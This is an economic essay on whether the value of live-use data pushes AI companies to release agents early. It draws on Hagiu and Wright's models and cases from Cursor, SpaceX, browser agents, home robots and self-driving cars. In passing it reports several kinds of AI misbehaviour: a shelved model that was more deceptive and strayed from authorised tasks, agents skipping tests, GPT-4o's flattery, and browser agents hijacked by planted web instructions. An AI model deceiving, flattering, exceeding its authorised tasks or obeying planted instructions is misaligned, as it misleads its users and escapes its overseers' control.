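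## Does the need for data bring releases forward?

Delaying an agent's release leaves a company with no live data at all, rather than the stale data it would have if it delayed only training. If live use teaches an agent things that rivals can't learn elsewhere, a company that spends three more months on safety tests loses three months of learning as well as sales. A rival that releases in the meantime gets both, and may use what it learns to stay ahead. Critics fear that this pushes companies to release agents that aren't ready.

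The fear is that companies will release agents earlier to get data from their live use. Evidence that companies value this data doesn't show that they release earlier, because they could value it highly and still release on the day they would have chosen anyway.

### The economics of learning from customers

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) studies a cycle in which a company improves its product with data from its customers, the better product attracts more customers, and they supply more data. In the paper's model, an established firm and a newcomer compete for the same customers over successive periods. Each product has a basic value, plus a value that grows with the number of periods in which the firm has served customers. All the customers choose the better deal, so in each period one firm learns from all of them and the other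 learns nothing.

Let $s_I$ and $s_E$ be the basic values of the established firm's product and the newcomer's. Let $f_I(N)$ and $f_E(N)$ be the value that data add after $N$ periods of serving customers, and let $\delta$ be the value today of a dollar in the next period. The newcomer wins if $s_E-s_I\ge\Delta$, where

$$\Delta=(1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t\big[f_I(N_I+t)-f_E(N_E+t)\big]$$

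$\Delta$ is the established firm's advantage from data. It compares what each firm's data would add if that firm won every period from now on, with more weight on the near future.

Suppose the basic products are equally good and $\delta$ is 0.9. The established firm has learned all it can, which adds 10 to the value of its product. The newcomer has no data, but its better algorithm could add 15 after one period of use. Then $\Delta=10-0.9\times15=-3.5$, so the newcomer wins. It has to sell at 10 below cost in the first period, but it can charge 5 above cost in every period after that. Those later profits are worth 45 today, so it comes out 35 ahead. If it waited one period before starting, the same plan would be worth only 31.5 today, so delay would cost the firm 3.5 even though it loses money on every early sale.

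In Hagiu and Wright's model, firms charge low prices to get data early. An AI company could also get data early by releasing an unfinished agent and accepting the refunds, complaints and damage it causes. This extends their model, which doesn't include release dates or failures.

In the basic version of the model, the firm that creates the most value over time always wins, so nothing is wrong with a rush for customers. But Hagiu and Wright assume that customers know exactly what they are getting, and the model includes only the firms and their customers. A developer may not see that an agent skipped a test, and an agent that emails the wrong person harms somebody who never chose it. Even in the model, customers gain nothing from the winner's further learning, because the winner raises its price to match. Hagiu and Wright expect that customers would get some of the benefit under more realistic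 competition.

### Where the advantage runs out

Data from customers often gives a firm less of a lead than its investors hope. Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* gives the example of smart thermostats, which learn a household's habits so quickly that Nest, the first company to make them, soon had serious competitors. If most of the learning comes from a modest amount of use, a company that releases six months late can catch up in a few weeks.

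Cursor reported gains of a few per cent from training its agent on live use, which could mean that agents, like thermostats, soon gain little from more data. But Hagiu and Wright also describe products whose value depends on rare cases. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy after a moderate amount of driving but need far more to reach 99.99%, and that last improvement is worth the most because lives depend on it. Extra data is likewise worth more for an agent that moves money than for one that suggests variable names.

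The data may also go out of date. Cursor retrains every few hours partly because old records no longer match the current model. A rival that starts a year late therefore doesn't need a year's worth of old sessions, though it needs enough users to supply new ones.

Rivals can copy some improvements without any data. Anyone who uses Composer can see that it asks a question before a risky edit, and can train another agent to do the same. Hagiu and Wright contrast visible features like this with improvements hidden inside a process, such as how a call centre assigns its staff. If an agent got better at choosing which of 40 files to open first, that improvement would be much harder to copy.

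Other sources of data can also replace customers, as simulated environments did for most of Composer 2's training. But an example from Hagiu and Wright suggests why they may not replace customers completely. The company x.ai made an agent that arranged meetings by email. When its founder was asked whether Google's huge stock of calendars and messages threatened the company, he replied that Google had no relevant data, because none of those messages showed how people respond to an agent. This is also the best reason to think that a company has to release an agent to learn certain things about it.

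Some learning helps only the customer who supplied the data. A coding agent that learns one bank's conventions becomes harder for that bank to replace, but no more attractive to a hospital. When a product learns both from each customer individually and from all customers together, Hagiu and Wright find that customers want the product they expect others to choose. An early release could then help a company by making its agent look like the likely winner, regardless of how useful the data were. In their model, this is also the situation in which the worse firm can win the market.

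The venture capital firm Greylock argues in *RL in Real Life* that a product that keeps learning from its users gets the "biggest self-reinforcing product moat", but says "the jury is still out" on products that improve themselves. Most of the companies it spoke to were only experimenting, and the leading AI labs expected better general models to remove the need for many specialised ones.

### How much earlier?

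A simple model shows how data could move a release date. A company has an agent that would do a million tasks a day and bring in $600,000. Each failure costs the company $20 in refunds, support and lost customers. If a fraction $q$ of tasks fail, the company gains from releasing as soon as

$$q\le\frac{R+D}{nk}$$

where $R$ is daily revenue, $D$ is the daily value of the data, $n$ is the number of tasks and $k$ is the cost of a failure to the company. If the data are worth nothing, the company releases at a failure rate of 3%. If they are worth $400,000 a day, it releases at 5%.

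Some of the harm falls on other people. Suppose each failure costs society $100 in all, including the company's $20:

| Daily gain | Failure rate at which the company releases | Failure rate that the full cost justifies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue alone, $600,000 | 3% | 0.6% |
| Revenue and data, $1,000,000 | 5% | 1% |

Suppose work before release halves the agent's failure rate every six months. The rate then takes about 4.4 months to fall from 5% to 3%, so the data bring the release forward by about 4.4 months. It takes about 14 months to fall from 5% to 1%, so the company releases about 14 months too early.

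But it would also release 14 months too early if the data were worthless, because 3% is five times 0.6%, just as 5% is five times 1%. The gap comes entirely from the harm the company doesn't pay for. The data make the gap more costly, because failures at launch cost other people $4 million a day instead of $2.4 million. Making the company pay the full $100 would close the gap in both cases, while banning training on live use would only delay the release by 4.4 months.

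This assumes that data worth $400,000 to the company are worth as much to society as a whole. If three quarters of that value comes from customers taken from rivals, society gains only $700,000 a day from the release, which justifies a failure rate of 0.7%. The company then releases about 17 months too early, and competition for data does add to the problem.

Rules that force companies to share data would make the data less valuable to the company that collects it. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a newcomer that expects to receive its rival's data anyway offers customers a smaller subsidy, and customers can end up worse off. Hagiu and Wright (2021) warn that compulsory sharing and limits on the use of personal data can both backfire on customers. If an agent is unsafe, though, a weaker incentive to gather data may be a good thing. If sharing cut the value of the data from $400,000 a day to $100,000,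 the company in the example would wait until its failure rate fell to 3.5% before releasing the agent.

### Why a small release may be enough

Diminishing returns from data change the result, because a company can release to some users first. Suppose a preview with 1% of the tasks yields half the value of the data. Each day, its 10,000 tasks bring in $6,000 in revenue and data worth $200,000. Even if each failure costs $100, the preview is worthwhile at a failure rate of up to about 20%.

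Going from the preview to a full release adds $794,000 and 990,000 tasks a day. If the full cost of failures is counted, that step is justified only once the failure rate falls to 0.8%, compared with 1% when no preview was possible. The company itself would wait for 4% instead of 5%. So when extra data has strongly diminishing returns, the need for it brings a preview forward and delays the full release.

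Hagiu and Wright also consider S-shaped learning curves, which give the opposite result. On these curves, a product learns almost nothing until it has a minimum amount of data, and then improves quickly. Training on users' reactions probably follows such a curve, since Cursor needs large batches to see any progress. Finding faults does not follow one, since 31 people were enough to show that two commercial agents misjudged what their users knew.

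The size of an early release is therefore a clue to its purpose. A company can start with a thousand people if it wants to find out what goes wrong, but it needs many more to collect rewards for training.

### What SpaceX bought with Cursor

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Two months later it signed an agreement with Cursor that included an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. In its *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock-market listing, SpaceX attributes the appeal of software development to its "high-quality structured data, rapid feedback cycles and frequent, mission-critical usage". The filing lists the prompts, repeated attempts and design decisions that Cursor records in coding sessions, and SpaceX expects access to them to improve Grok.

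The same passage gives other reasons. Coding agents create steady demand for computing power, which SpaceX sells, and Cursor's editor would put Grok in front of many developers. Elsewhere in the filing, SpaceX predicts that computing capacity will decide who leads in AI. Companies write a prospectus to attract investors, so the filing's praise for the data and the data centres is not neutral evidence.

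Outside analysts differed on what made Cursor valuable. PitchBook (2026) thought SpaceX was paying for Cursor's model, its cycle of data and improvement, and its distribution. Morningstar's *SpaceX* emphasised the staff, who could quickly adapt Grok to coding. Semafor cited the data, the subscription revenue and the chance to build a rival to Codex, Claude Cowork and Antigravity. Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of its financial year, according to Fortune (2026). Sunil (2026) reports in *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* that when the deal closed in August, Cursor named access to SpaceX's processors as its own benefit. Cursor also contributed to SpaceX's $7.6 billion in AI revenue for the third quarter, according to Gerut (2026) in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

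Nobody outside the deal can say what share of the price was for data. Cursor was already raising money at a valuation of $50 billion, according to PitchBook, and the purchase price was 30 times its yearly revenue of about $2 billion. If, as a rough guess, a tenth of the $60 billion was for data that would stay useful for five years, the data was worth about $3.3 million a day, or 60% of Cursor's daily revenue at the time. The invented company above valued its data at two thirds of its revenue, so its figures are not absurd for a business like Cursor's, but a different guess would give a very different result.

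SpaceX didn't have to own Cursor to use the data. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026, and Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, reports that the purchase became final only in August. The April agreement already provided for the two companies to improve Grok together. If SpaceX had abandoned the purchase, it would have owed Cursor $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. The larger sum may have been partly a price for the data and the joint work without the company, but it also had to compensate Cursor for tying itself to one buyer.

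### What the data did for Grok 4.5

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data. The data recorded developers working with agents and existing software, so the model could learn how people work and how agents use tools. This is far more customer data than the billions of tokens used in one cycle of Composer's live training, but the description doesn't mention rewards based on users' reactions. For reinforcement learning, the two companies used difficult problems in environments that groups of agents built and tested. Some of those environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to make.

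The training data also included research papers and tasks from science, mathematics and office work, so outsiders can't tell how much the Cursor sessions helped without a second model trained on everything except those sessions. Cursor's own benchmark can't be used to measure this, because an old copy of Cursor's codebase accidentally got into the training data and gave Grok 4.5 an advantage. Cursor left the benchmark out of the published results for that reason.

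According to Axios' *Scoop*, SpaceX reported that Grok 4.5 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks but, even with the data, did not claim that it beat competitors' largest and latest models. Grok 4.5's clearest advantage was its price of $6 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.8.

The purchase also does not show that anybody released an agent early. Cursor's sessions came from a product that people were already paying for, and SpaceX obtained them through a contract. A rich company that can buy sessions has less need to launch an unready agent. Small companies may have more reason to launch early, since a start-up that has seen Cursor's price knows that a large stock of sessions could make it more valuable to a buyer.

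### Browser agents

Browser agents are a harder test, because companies released them knowing that websites could hijack them. In August 2025, Anthropic offered the first version of Claude in Chrome to 1,000 subscribers. In Anthropic's own tests, planted instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new defences and 11.2% with them.

Anthropic publicly gave learning from live use as a reason for releasing when it did. It said that internal tests couldn't reproduce the variety of people's browsing or the attacks they would meet, and that it wanted to see which protections worked in practice. But these aims concern finding faults, and a thousand users suited that purpose better than they suited training on rewards.

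OpenAI released its Atlas browser to a much wider public that October, and its head of security, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that week that prompt injection was still unsolved. A launch on that scale could have supplied plenty of training data, but OpenAI did not train on the pages people visited unless they opted in, which would be odd if it had hurried the release to collect that data. Conversations with the browser's assistant did fall under the ordinary ChatGPT training setting. Perplexity had released its Comet browser three months earlier, and fear of losing users to it would explain the release date just as well.

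Hostile pages can also corrupt what an agent learns from live use, so the data from an early release may be worth less than the company expects.

### Robots with remote operators

The most direct statement comes from 1X, a maker of home robots. In October 2025, it began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot that costs $20,000. When NEO couldn't do a chore by itself, an employee could operate it remotely and see the customer's home through its cameras. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told The Wall Street Journal that 1X couldn't improve the product without customers' data, and that buyers had to accept this.

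Data collection is plainly part of the deal here. The operator's movements show the robot how to do the task, so 1X can train it by imitation, in homes far more varied than a laboratory. But Børnich's remark doesn't establish that the need for data brought the release forward. A young company also needs orders and publicity, and he didn't say that 1X would have waited for a more capable robot if it could have got the data elsewhere.

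Remote operation also changes the release-timing model. An operator can prevent some failures, which lowers the harm on the day of release, but the company has to pay the operator and the customer has to let a stranger see inside their home. This makes the data much less of a free by-product than a coding agent's logs.

### Two ways to collect driving data

Hagiu and Wright's point about rare cases applies most strongly to driving, so makers of self-driving cars should feel great pressure to get them on the road early. Tesla and Waymo responded to this pressure in opposite ways.

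Tesla sold its driver-assistance system to ordinary customers, who had to watch the road and take over when necessary. In a plan published in July 2016, Elon Musk estimated that regulators around the world would want about 6 billion miles of experience before they approved full self-driving, and that Tesla's customers were adding just over 3 million a day. At that pace, collecting the miles would take about five and a half years. A company that had waited for a finished system before selling any cars would have had no miles from customers.

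Musk's plan looks like strong evidence for the critics because it ties data to Tesla's strategy, but it gives safety as the most important reason for selling partial autonomy then rather than later. He argued that the system, used properly, was already safer than a person driving alone, so delay would lead to more deaths. Readers may doubt that he was right or that this was his real motive.

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, paid trained drivers to supervise its cars and relied heavily on simulation. It opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Despite having data from far more miles of customer driving, Tesla didn't start carrying passengers in its own robotaxis until 2025, with an employee in the car.

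The comparison is imperfect because Waymo used more sensors, relied on detailed maps and kept to small areas. Still, Waymo's example shows that a company can develop a self-driving car without selling an unfinished system to the public. Waymo could do this because its parent company was willing to pay test drivers for years, which a start-up could hardly have afforded. So the pressure to release early may depend on how much money a company has as well as on how useful the data are.

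### OpenAI's case for releasing gradually

OpenAI has long defended early releases on safety grounds. In 2023 it argued that no amount of testing can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system, so learning from real use is an essential part of making later systems safe. It had already released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months. It started with the smallest and watched for misuse before publishing the next.

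The simple model leaves out a good argument for earlier release. If only live use can reveal a fault, the fault will still be there after another year of testing. Delay then protects nobody, and the company can only limit how many people are exposed when the fault appears. Several of the failures described earlier fit this pattern at least partly, including the flattery that users noticed within two days of the GPT-4o update. But some of OpenAI's testers already had doubts about the update, and a test group is useful only if the company acts on unwelcome findings.

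The argument from the need for data supports a preview better than a wide release, and it doesn't apply to faults that a company already knows about. Anthropic, for example, already knew that web pages could hijack a browser agent. It could still learn from live use which defences worked against real attacks, but adding users also exposed more people to those attacks.

Companies sometimes hold a model back. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal report that Reuters was following said the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and acknowledges that its stricter requirements are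 slowing releases.

This is evidence against the idea that the need for data always outweighs other concerns, but it is a mild test. OpenAI already had an earlier Astra model and hundreds of millions of users, so shelving one version interrupted neither its revenue nor its supply of sessions. Suppose a new version would bring in $60,000 more a day in revenue and $40,000 more in data than the old one. At a million tasks a day and a cost of $20 per failure, a failure rate just half a percentage point higher would cancel that gain, and the company should not release a version that fails more often than that. The pressure from data should be strongest when, unlike GPT-6.1 Astra, a product is the company's first of its kind and there is no existing live use to fall back on.

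### Evidence that could decide it

Release dates have many causes, and companies rarely separate them in public announcements. Axios reports that Grok 4.5 came out the day before OpenAI made GPT-5.6 widely available. OpenAI had first limited GPT-5.6's release at the US government's request. Those two dates mostly reflect competition and politics, so an outsider can infer little from them about the value of data.

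Internal launch records would be much better evidence. A company choosing a release date usually compares it with at least one alternative, and someone records what it would lose by waiting. If the records include an estimate of lost training data, and the company chose an earlier date after someone raised it, the critics are right about that release. If they cover only revenue, rivals and test results, the data were probably a by-product of the release. Records of postponed launches matter just as much, because looking only at early releases would make every company seem hasty.

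It would also help to know how a company used its first sessions. If 1X or Anthropic trained on them within weeks, that would support the idea that they released early to collect data, which their public statements only suggest. If a company used them only to write tests and fix faults, its claim to be releasing gradually for safety would be more credible. The records should also show whether it stopped expanding the preview when it found a serious fault.

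Even without access to these papers, researchers could compare releases to individuals with releases to businesses, whose sessions companies generally don't train on. If the need for data brings releases forward, agents should reach individuals earlier than businesses, and the gap should be widest at companies that train on individuals' sessions by default. However, businesses are also slower to approve new software, which would produce a similar gap. A clearer test would be to compare one company's releases before and after it changes its policy on training. GitHub began training on individuals' Copilot sessions in April 2026, so researchers could check whether new Copilot features have since reached individuals with less testing than before, while testing for business customers stayed the same.
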